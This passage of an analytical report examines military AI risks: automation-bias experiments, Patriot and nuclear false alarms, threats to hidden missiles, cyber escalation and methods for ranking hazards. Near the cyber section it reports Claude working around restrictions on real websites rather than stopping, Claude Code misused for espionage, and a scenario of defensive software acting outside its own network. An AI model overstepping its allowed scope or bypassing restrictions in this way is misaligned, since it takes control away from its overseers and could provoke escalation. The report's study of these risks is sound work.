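*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers after advice in 14% of rounds and the civilians in 23%. The paper also gives lower figures, 6.5% and 11.6%, with much the same ratio. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, but this made almost no difference to the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice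 against a guide, the civilians still followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the machine more appropriately, and suggest that military education helped, though they can't prove it.

The cadets may have changed their minds less often because they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who are usually right have less reason to change their minds. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets aren't yet officers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how a targeting cell would behave.

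*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting by using a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military had used to choose targets. Its two experiments tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants showed algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Explaining the system's output reduced the aversion. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026) that appears to describe the same work reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, and that more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers stress that this is a single study with clear limits.

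This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a screen shows them. It is less clear that explanations make targeting safer, because an explanation that makes an officer more willing to strike helps only if the target is right and does harm otherwise.

Months of real use might also change people's habits in a way that a short experiment can't. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong about half the time. An officer who has found Maven right in hundreds of cases has much more reason to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The aircraft task also couldn't test omissions, in which the software fails to flag something and the user never looks for it. War on the Rocks (2026) warns of a similar problem in command posts,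 where software that sorts information for speed may discard options before the commander knows they exist. A commander who distrusted the recommendation on the screen still wouldn't see those options.

### Accidents and disputed strikes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In March, one battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired. In April, Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. British investigators concluded that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated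 decision aid and worsened because units habitually relied on automatic settings.

The Patriot's software followed fixed rules and didn't use machine learning, so the case concerns automation more than AI. But it shows that trained crews under time pressure can act on a machine's wrong label, with fatal results. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite error when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Training crews only to distrust the machine would make another shootdown like this more likely.

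In the summer of 2025, the US Navy's tests of drone boats off California went wrong at least twice. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and another hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. The captain survived. Reuters obtained video of the collision, but the explanation is less certain because it came from an unnamed source, who blamed both software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. If a drone boat accelerated without an order near the Spratlys, a Chinese captain might mistake it for an attack.

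Fact is hardest to separate from allegation in the Iran war. Maven was in use throughout the campaign, including on the first day, when a deadly strike hit a school. The reported cause was out-of-date intelligence, but that doesn't establish whether the software contributed, because old information can also mislead people who aren't using AI. In 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists after intelligence officers had used outdated maps to help pick the target.

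To blame AI for the strike on the school, investigators would need to show that the software proposed the building as a target, or that the pace it allowed left nobody time to check the file. The second is plausible, since Kahn and colleagues relay reports that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes when it used to take hours or days, but those reports don't establish that this happened here. Admiral Cooper's assurance about human decisions doesn't rule out the software as a cause either, since a person can approve a target based on outdated data.

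Some early allegations about AI targeting were overstated. Reports from Gaza said that users of Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected militants, had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, any fault lay mainly with the commanders' rules, and better software alone wouldn't have fixed it.

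### Why nobody can give a failure rate

A government weighing these systems would ideally know their failure rate, the number of serious errors divided by the number of uses. The public figures for the Iran war aren't enough to calculate it, because they include the number of targets struck but not the number of mistakes Maven made or the number that officers caught in time.

The Patriot air defense system's failure rate in the 2003 Iraq war depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. By one US Army researcher's count, American Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, which is a failure rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the rate per sortie was roughly one in 20,000. Both figures are correct, but they would lead a general to opposite conclusions. The 18% figure is also very imprecise, because two failures in 11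 are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

Armed forces keep error rates secret because an opponent could exploit them, and they hide how their software recognises a target for the same reason. Officials also gain little from announcing failures, and the public learned of the drone-boat collision through the press. Testers can measure error rates in private, but only for the conditions they think to include and the version they test, so a software update can make the results useless.

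Even complete openness wouldn't provide enough evidence about crises between great powers, because there have been so few. The false alarms of the Cold War add only a handful of cases, all with much older technology. If the next ten crises in which both sides relied on AI all ended peacefully, the true risk of war in each could still be as high as one in four, by the usual statistical standard. Ten such crises might take decades to occur, and the software would change almost completely in that time.

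## How does AI affect nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on their command systems?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Militaries can use AI software within NC3 to help officers interpret a warning. A rival can also use AI to threaten nuclear forces by finding hidden missiles or breaking into the networks that carry orders.

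### Where AI can enter NC3

| Part of NC3 | Task | Possible use of AI | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Satellites and radars watch for launches | Telling a missile's heat from sunlight or a fire | The software meets something its training data left out |
| Data fusion | Officers combine reports from many sensors | Estimating how likely an attack is | One false report distorts the whole estimate |
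| Planning | Staff prepare targets and options | Drafting and ranking the options | Cautious options drop off the list |
| Communications | Networks carry warnings and orders | Routing messages around damage, spotting intruders | The software blocks a genuine message |
| Launch authority | A leader decides and crews obey | Deciding in the leader's place | A launch that nobody ordered |

The boundary of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is hard to define. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and far more ordinary military networks and sensors feed into the nuclear systems or could. An AI tool could therefore influence a nuclear warning even if its developers never thought of the tool as nuclear.

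SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that all nine nuclear-armed states have shown interest in military AI, but they reveal little about its use in their nuclear forces. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, pieced together what official and unofficial sources disclose about three of them. The United States publishes the most. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, testified that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and the agency that maintains American warheads has a strategy for using AI to design parts and monitor the stockpile. Outside analysts think China is building a layered network of early-warning satellites and radars, and AI could help officers sift the data. Indian officials have declined to discuss the subject with Saalman.

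Her survey also lists dozens of AI-enabled functions in missiles, bombers and drones. Many, such as better missile guidance, have little to do with who decides to launch. Much of the material comes from technical, media and industry reports, so the survey is stronger evidence of AI's spread around nuclear forces than of its use in launch decisions.

Leaders seem least likely to hand over launch authority to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed it would soon be out of office, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up such power. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) treats their statement as a sign of shared concern. But a human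 making that decision could still depend on software for almost everything they know about the attack.

### How advice can shape a launch decision

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine might take half that or less. Officers need some of this time to detect and confirm the launch, so a president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

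In a hypothetical crisis, software combines a flash seen by a satellite, a gap in radar coverage and the movement of some bombers. It reports an attack with 94% confidence and shows the president three ranked ways to retaliate, each with a deadline. A human is in the loop because the president makes the decision, but she hasn't seen the original data. She doesn't know that the estimate would fall to 40% if the radar gap were a routine fault, or that the software ranked "wait for confirmation" fourth and left it off the screen. Meaningful human control would require giving her some information that hadn't passed through the same software, and enough time to use it.

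American policy partly recognises this. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" on nuclear use, which covers advice as well as launch. But the Pentagon didn't publish a new review in 2025, and the 2022 wording might be satisfied by an officer who approves the software's assessment without checking it. Sun's warning that the human role often shrinks to formal approval applies here too. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania expects that even the perception of an attack on a partner's territory, such as Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan, could lead commanders to defer to an AI system. If so, software could help escalate a conventional conflict towards nuclear use long before anyone discusses a launch.

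Software also can't supply information that the sensors never collected. Sun, in his reply to Sisson, points out that it is often technically impossible to tell nuclear delivery systems from conventional ones. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either kind of warhead. A program might correctly identify a DF-26 launch and still not be able to determine whether a nuclear attack had begun.

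There is still a case for using AI in early warning. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Saalman cites some Chinese academics who expect more reliable detection to reduce misjudgement. Earlier warning would give leaders more time to think only if their staff used the extra minutes to check the warning rather than to prepare a faster response.

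### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live warning computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and screens there showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

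On 3 June 1980, screens at the US Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then about 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors had detected no launch. A 46-cent chip had failed and was putting 2s into messages that should have contained only 0s.

The Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and that he didn't fully trust the new system, but he also said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for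 missile exhaust.

In all three cases, officers compared the alarm with something outside the system that raised it. The Americans had other sensors, while Petrov relied mainly on his idea of how a war would start. Such background knowledge can greatly change the probability that an alarm is real. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 10 million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. If a crisis has raised the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. A confidence score therefore means little unless the officer knows what assumptions about the political situation were built into the software.

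These cases are limited evidence about AI. None of the computers used machine learning, and a modern program trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the sunlight that triggered the Soviet false alarm. Human judgement also has a mixed record, as the crew of the Vincennes showed when it overrode a correct identification. None of the officers in the three cases could have launched anything alone, so other people might have stopped the process later. The cases may also be a biased sample, because few historians might have survived to study a false alarm that led to nuclear war.

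The cases do support keeping some sources of warning independent of one another. If an AI system merged satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single estimate, officers might be unable to compare the sources as the American officers did, unless they could still see each one separately. Petrov also distrusted his system because it was new, and he might have believed one that had been right for ten years.

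### Why a threat to hidden missiles creates pressure to fire early

Nuclear powers hide part of their forces so that no first strike can destroy them all. They keep some missiles on submarines, and Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks. AI could help an opponent search for both. It can sort satellite images much faster than analysts and combine them with intercepted radio signals to estimate where a truck has gone. It could also pick out a submarine's faint sounds from background noise or direct a group of underwater drones to follow it.

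In a 2018 Tsinghua University report summarised by Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could cause trouble by making retaliation less credible, even if it could not find every missile. They described Chinese and Russian concern that the United States would learn to track mobile launchers. Americans have a similar concern about their submarines. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, warned that AI and better sensors could expose the submarines, and suggested exploring truck-mounted missiles as a supplement.

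A simple calculation shows why such fears matter. Suppose a government thinks its rival will attack with probability *p*. If the government strikes first, war is certain and it suffers a loss *F*. If it waits, it suffers a loss *W* only if the rival attacks, so its average loss is *p* × *W*. Judged only by these losses, striking first looks better when *p* is greater than *F*/*W*.

When both sides can retaliate whatever happens, striking first brings little advantage. With *F* at 95 and *W* at 100, the government would have to be 95% sure that an attack was coming to justify striking first. If it believed that AI had exposed most of its missiles, so that a first strike by its rival would leave it defenceless, *W* might rise to 190 and the threshold would fall to 50%. A rival that made the same calculation would see that the government had become more likely to fire, and would raise its own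 estimate of *p*. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The calculation depends only on what each government believes, so it applies whether or not the search software works. Black and colleagues gave a similar warning about the balance between offence and defence. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026), an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, writes that governments may overestimate or underestimate what AI gives each side. Jiang mentions experts who already think AI favours attack so strongly that whoever strikes first will win.

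The calculation considers only waiting and firing, but most governments would surely try something else first. They could send more submarines to sea, drive launchers out of their bases or build more warheads. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia all want to upgrade their arsenals, partly by deploying more strategic weapons. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. A government could also plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, before any missiles landed. That would protect its own missiles but make a false alarm like Petrov's much more dangerous.

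### Why hidden missiles may stay hidden

No public evidence shows that any state can track all of a rival's submarines or mobile missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without one confirmed kill. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but an attacker would still need an almost perfect strike to escape nuclear retaliation. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt were independent, it would have only a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. On average five would survive, and their missiles could destroy several cities.

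However, the attempts might not be independent. If one program were searching for all 100 launchers and had learned to recognise a feature they shared, it might find nearly every one. But if the defender discovered that feature and covered it, the program could miss them all. An attacker wouldn't easily know which had happened, which is a reason for caution.

Decoys make the search harder still. If the defender mixes 400 dummy trucks with its 100 launchers and the software can't tell them apart, an attacker that fires one warhead at each of 200 trucks would destroy 40 launchers on average and leave 60. Dummies cost far less than warheads, so the defender can probably afford to add them faster than the attacker adds warheads, provided the dummies keep fooling the sensors.

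Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks there is a lot of hype about AI's effect on deterrence, such as the argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress toward superintelligent AI could create openings for a disarming preventive strike. She contrasts this with the work of more cautious writers such as Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who has argued that AI will help states to deceive as well as to detect. Jiang likewise expects nuclear deterrence to keep working as long as retaliatory forces remain reliable. He reports that some Chinese experts see a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which China has made, as a way to relieve time pressure on decisions. A government that plans only to retaliate can wait until the first missile lands to decide, but it needs to believe that enough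 of its own missiles will survive.

The case that concealment would thwart a disarming strike in the near future is convincing, but each side may still fear one because neither can inspect the other's search software. Chen and Zhu listed deception and attacks on an opponent's sensors among a defender's options, but warned that these could lead to misjudgement and accidental escalation. A column of dummy trucks leaving a base at night might look like preparation for a launch. Blinding a satellite that also gave early warning would be worse, because its owner might think a nuclear attack had begun.

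### Perimeter and Poseidon

The Soviet Union feared a disarming strike, so it automated part of its retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand in the West, entered service in 1985. Most accounts from former Soviet officers agree on how it works. Leaders switch it on in a crisis. It then monitors the country for signs of nuclear explosions, such as tremors, flashes and radiation, and checks whether the General Staff still answers. If it detects explosions and gets no answer, it passes launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

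If these accounts are right, a human still makes the last decision. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty, and there is no public evidence that it uses machine learning. The system may make leaders more patient, since they can wait out a doubtful warning if they trust that retaliation will follow their deaths. But a few officers in a bunker might have to judge whether the sensors were right while cut off from anyone who could correct a mistake.

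Poseidon, a newer project, is a nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered underwater drone that Vladimir Putin unveiled in 2018. In October 2025 he announced that Russia had tested it under nuclear power for the first time. Russia presents it as a way around American missile defences, so it too comes from the fear that retaliation might fail. CSET published an article about what would happen if such a drone lost its way and entered another state's waters. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so its operators might be unable to recall it or even learn where it was. The extent of Poseidon's autonomy is not public. If its crew sets the target before launch, it is no more an autonomous weapon than a ballistic missile is, but it would still have to navigate for days without help.

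### When automated cyber defences react to each other

A missile that survives an attack is useless for retaliation if its crew never receives the order. China's strategists therefore worry about American cyber operations as well as American sensors. Jiang connects this concern to "left-of-launch", the American strategy of disabling an enemy's missiles before they fire, in part by hacking their command systems. He adds that AI systems that analyse data for NC3 could also become targets. For example, an intruder might corrupt their training data, causing them to misread a harmless event.

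Jiang has also described how a crisis could begin without anyone ordering an attack. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). With some invented details, the exchange might go like this during a confrontation over Taiwan:

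1. American software that guards a satellite ground station notices unusual traffic. The cause could be a spy, a criminal or a badly configured computer.
2. The software blocks the traffic. Its operators have also allowed it to act outside its own network, so it disables the computer in China from which the traffic seems to come.
3. That computer is part of a military network that carries both conventional and nuclear messages. Chinese officers see one of their links to missile units fail in the middle of a crisis.
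4. Chinese software classifies the failure as an attack on NC3 and disables the American ground station.
5. The station also relays early-warning data. American officers can no longer see part of China, and both governments have minutes to decide whether the other one ordered an attack.

The exchange would have stopped at the second step if the American software could act only within its own network. The third step is dangerous because one network serves two purposes, and Jiang notes that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) may well include many civilian and dual-use systems. An American attacker might not know that it had touched a nuclear link. Sisson, who published proposals alongside Jiang's in September 2026, adds that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. Both want red lines around nuclear command systems.

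No such exchange is on the public record. The United States, China and Russia have broken into each other's networks for decades, and have usually responded with accusations, sanctions or more hacking. That history is somewhat reassuring, but people rather than AI carried out most of those operations, and none is known to have blinded an early-warning system during a military crisis. Spying is also hard to distinguish from preparation for sabotage, because an intruder who can read messages on a network may later be able to block them.

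The evidence that AI can run cyber operations at scale is much firmer. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described attackers misusing its Claude Code model. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government bodies, and the model did 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The campaign was espionage, mostly against civilian targets, and nuclear networks are harder to reach. Some are so old that ordinary hacking tools may not work on them. Until 2019, one American system for sending nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks. But if a small team can now direct dozens of intrusions, defenders have more suspicious activity to deal with and a stronger reason to automate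 their response.

AI systems have also exceeded their instructions outside any conflict. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal. None of these actions involved weapons, but if a rival's military AI did something similar to a government's website during a period of tension, that government might find it hard to believe the action was unintended.

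Defenders may fare better than these incidents suggest. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will give attackers opportunities in the short term and defenders an advantage in the long term. Better defences would make NC3 harder to penetrate, but they wouldn't remove the danger in Jiang's scenario, which begins with a defence that works quickly and reaches too far.

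### Models and the organisations that use them

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in November 2026 that the military consequences of AI depend more on how armed forces build it into their training, doctrine and routines than on the abilities of any one model. That process usually takes years. The centre also argued that public debate starts from the wrong picture, an algorithm that launches a nuclear weapon by itself. Governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow, though they haven't formally committed themselves against it.

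The false alarm of 1979 fits this argument well. The computers displayed the data they had received, and the fault lay in a routine that let exercise data reach the live system. The United States later built a separate facility for such tests. Chinese nuclear command is another example. Saalman cites an analysis predicting that orders would go straight from the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, to the launch units. If software misled the people at the top, few people below them might have the standing to question the order, however good or bad the model was.

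The argument applies less well to cyber operations, because the model itself may choose the next action. A commander can order an AI agent to stay inside its own network, but Claude's behaviour on real websites suggests that such a restriction won't always hold. Anthropic still used an organisational remedy, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If a military discovered the same fault in its cyber defences during a crisis, it could do something similar only by switching them off when it most feared an attack.

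## How can risks be ranked when their probabilities are unknown?

No government has enough testers, money or negotiating time to deal with misread ships, false nuclear warnings and overreaching cyber defences all at once, so it has to decide what to tackle first. The usual method is to score each hazard with a short formula:

Risk = probability × seriousness

An insurer can estimate the probability of a car accident because it has records on millions of drivers. Armed forces have no comparable records for military AI, since they keep failure rates secret and crises between great powers are rare. Sisson notes that there is no widely accepted method for estimating the probability of any one AI-caused crisis, or even of a broad category of such crises.

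Analysts can try to estimate a scenario's unknown probability from the probabilities of its steps. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes a technique that treats a scenario as a chain of events and multiplies the chances of each event, given the ones before it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI early-warning system has a 50% chance of producing a serious false alarm in any year, and that there is a 5% chance that the alarm comes during a crisis, a 20% chance that officers then fail to dismiss it, and a 20% chance that a leader then orders a launch. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance per year of a launch that happens this way.

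The chain shows where the number comes from, and analysts can revise a single link when a false alarm provides new evidence. But small errors multiply, so if each of the last three figures should have been 30% lower, the correct result is only about a third of the original. The final link is also close to guesswork, because no leader has ever ordered a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm.

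### Counting scenarios and ranking by maturity

Sisson proposes two substitutes for probability. One is for negotiators to list the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system, such as surveillance, command-and-control or cyber software, might cause a crisis, either because it fails or because a government uses it. The kind with the longest list would rank first. This requires no statistics, and two delegations could draw up the lists together.

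Sisson acknowledges that the resulting weights are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every scenario. Before June 1980, few people would have listed a faulty 46-cent chip as a way to start a nuclear alert. The count also depends on how finely people divide the scenarios. "A drone mistakes a civilian ship for a warship" could be one scenario, or five if someone lists ferries, trawlers, tankers, yachts and coast guard cutters separately. Ranking by the count also assumes that all the scenarios are about equally likely, a probability estimate that nobody has defended.

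Alternatively, negotiators could rank systems by maturity, meaning how soon each will be ready for use in a military platform. Outsiders can find some evidence of this in budgets, procurement notices and parades. But the ranking relies on predictions about product development, so negotiators would have to keep revising it. They might neglect a dangerous technology because it seemed far from ready. Armed forces might also be least willing to limit a mature system they have just paid for.

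Neither substitute includes the harm a crisis would do, so Sisson lets states add it. They could sort hazards by expected harm to civilians, and use the scenario count or maturity only to order hazards that are about equally harmful. They could also combine harm with either substitute in a single score, for example by multiplying it by the number of scenarios. Or they could ignore harm and start with whatever is about to enter service. She concedes that there is no basis for expecting any of these rankings to prevent more crises than the others.

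### Two hazards under each method

The choice of method matters, as this example with invented figures shows. Each risk's score is its yearly probability multiplied by the harm it would do. An early-warning error that leads to nuclear use has a probability of 0.1% and would do 1,000 units of harm, so it scores 1.0. A drone swarm accident has a probability of 5% and would do 10 units of harm, so it scores 0.5 and ranks second. But if the estimated probability of the early-warning error was three times too high, its true score is 0.33 and the drone accident ranks first.

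A threefold error is small for an estimate of this kind, and anything more than a twofold error would have been enough to change the order. The seriousness figures are no more certain. If a government rated a nuclear war at 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the early-warning error would score 10, and its estimated probability would have to be more than 20 times too high to change the order.

Suppose also that negotiators can think of four scenarios for the early-warning error and 12 for the drone accident. Suppose too that the early-warning software is eight years from deployment and the drone swarm is one year away.

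| Method | Early-warning error | Drone-swarm accident | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability × seriousness | 1.0 | 0.5 | Early warning |
| The same, with the early-warning probability cut to a third | 0.33 | 0.5 | Drone swarm |
| Number of scenarios | 4 | 12 | Drone swarm |
| Number of scenarios × seriousness | 4,000 | 120 | Early warning |
| Years to deployment | 8 | 1 | Drone swarm |
| Seriousness, with maturity to break ties | 1,000 | 10 | Early warning |

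The order of the two risks depends on the ranking method. Except for the corrected formula in the second row, methods that include seriousness rank the early-warning error first, and the rest rank the drone accident first. Two officials who disagree about the order may therefore agree on every fact and differ only over how much weight to give a very large but unlikely harm.

Some rankings hold under every method in the table. Consider a supply program that sometimes sends spare parts to the wrong base, with a probability of 2% a year, one unit of harm, two foreseeable scenarios and three years to deployment. The drone accident is more likely, more harmful, easier to foresee and nearer in time, so it ranks above the supply error whichever method is used. Decision theorists call this dominance. The ranking also tolerates large errors in the estimates. The supply error scores only 0.02, and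 its true probability would have to be 25 times the estimate for it to match the drone accident. The early-warning error also ranks above the supply error, except when risks are ranked by maturity alone.

Neither of the two main hazards dominates the other, so a government has no good reason to drop either from its list, though it has reason to treat them differently. If the yearly probabilities stayed the same for 30 years, the chance of at least one drone accident would be about 79%, and the chance of at least one nuclear launch caused by an early-warning error would be about 3%. Armed forces could improve their rules after the first few drone accidents, but they can't plan to learn from a nuclear launch, so safeguards against it have to work from the start. This would still be true if the early-warning probability were a third as high or three times as high.

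### How engineers grade software

Engineers who build weapons face a smaller version of the same problem. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets out how American weapons programmes must find, rank and reduce hazards. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a version amended in September 2023 as current. In *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), the Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega reported that the amendment concerned harm to civilians and that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The Pentagon had not yet decided whether to revise the standard or turn to one from outside government. According to a 2023 presentation at a conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

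For most hazards, engineers rate severity on a four-level scale from negligible to catastrophic, and probability on a scale from improbable to frequent. They then use a matrix to combine the two ratings into a risk level of low, medium, serious or high. For example, a fault that could kill someone but is unlikely to occur during the item's life counts as a serious risk.

The Department of Defense doesn't let engineers rely on this matrix alone for software. Manufacturers may know how often a certain valve sticks, because they have sold thousands of them, but most software serves one application. The standard calls estimating the failure probability of a software function "difficult at best" and rules out using historical data to do it. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible harm with the degree of control that the software has, on a scale of five levels:

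1. **Autonomous:** the software acts, and nobody can reliably detect a fault and step in before it does harm.
2. **Semi-autonomous:** there is time for an independent safeguard to work, or the software displays information on which an operator must act at once.
3. **Redundant:** someone has to complete the command, or the software informs critical decisions, but several independent safeguards exist.
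4. **Influential:** the software informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to prevent an accident.
5. **No safety impact:** the software neither controls anything dangerous nor supplies information that matters for safety.

The combination produces an index from 1 to 5, which determines how thoroughly engineers must check the software. At index 1 they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 4 they only have to run safety tests. The index is closer to an instruction about where to look for risk than a measure of it. According to the standard, it "is not an assessment of risk".

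If a programme skips the checks for index 1, its manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, then either pay for the checks or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. The rule therefore treats an unknown risk as high until someone does the checks. Governments could use it in a crisis-prevention plan too, because it would stop them from treating the absence of known accidents as a sign of safety.

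### Grading software between states

A government would have to stretch the severity scale to apply the method to relations between states. The standard's worst category starts at one death or $10 million in losses, so a crashed fighter and a nuclear war would both count as "catastrophic". The table below uses the standard's index but reserves "catastrophic" for nuclear use, "critical" for an armed clash and "marginal" for lost equipment or time.

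| System | Software's control | Worst likely harm | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm that attacks without an operator | Autonomous | Critical | 1 |
| Early-warning display that merges all sensors and demands an immediate response | Semi-autonomous | Catastrophic | 1 |
| Early-warning display that shows several independent sensors separately | Redundant | Catastrophic | 2 |
| Program that suggests where to send spare parts | Influential | Marginal | 4 |

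Without using probabilities, this ranking agrees with the conclusions that held up in the numerical example. The drone swarm and the merged early-warning display deserve the fullest checks, and the supply program can wait. The ranking also reflects improvements in design. If a government let officers see each sensor separately, as American officers could during the false alarm of 1979, its early-warning display would move from index 1 to index 2.

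The method fails when a rival's reaction determines the harm. Engineers can estimate what happens if a drone hits a ship, but the standard doesn't address whether the ship's government will believe it was an accident. Suppose the drone accident's 10 units of harm consist of 5 for the damage itself and 5 for a 0.5% chance of a war that would do 1,000 units of harm. If planners have misjudged the rival and the chance of war is 5%, the accident's harm would be 55 units and its score would rise from 0.5 to 2.75.

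A safety measure can also create a new problem by changing how a rival reacts to a mistake. If a person has to approve every shot, the software has less control and the index may improve. But after a mistaken shot, the rival may more readily believe that the attack was deliberate, because somebody approved it. Human approval may still be worth requiring because it should prevent many of the mistakes, but the engineering table includes only that benefit and omits the rival's reaction.

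The standard also covers only unintentional harm, apart from some damage to the environment. Its table would leave out deliberate jamming and planned cyberattacks, although Sisson lists intentional disruption and destruction among the causes of a crisis. It would also leave out the risks of software that works perfectly. A program that reliably tracked an opponent's missile submarines might pass every safety check and still make that opponent consider firing first. For systems of this kind, a government would have to judge separately how its rivals will respond, because no engineering test can show that.

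### Estimates from experts and wargames

Governments often use probabilities that nobody has measured. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) recounts the journalist Bob Woodward's report that an American intelligence assessment in autumn 2022 gave a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. President Biden's fear of nuclear war apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. If leaders act on such estimates, it makes sense to ask how reliable the estimates are.

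Researchers use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking knowledgeable people for estimates. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, in what it called the largest systematic survey of experts on nuclear risk. The median participant spent nine hours on it. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts' median estimate of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2045 was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. In the numerical example, an error of more than twofold was enough to reverse the order, so estimates that differ fivefold between two well-informed groups cannot settle a ranking like that one.

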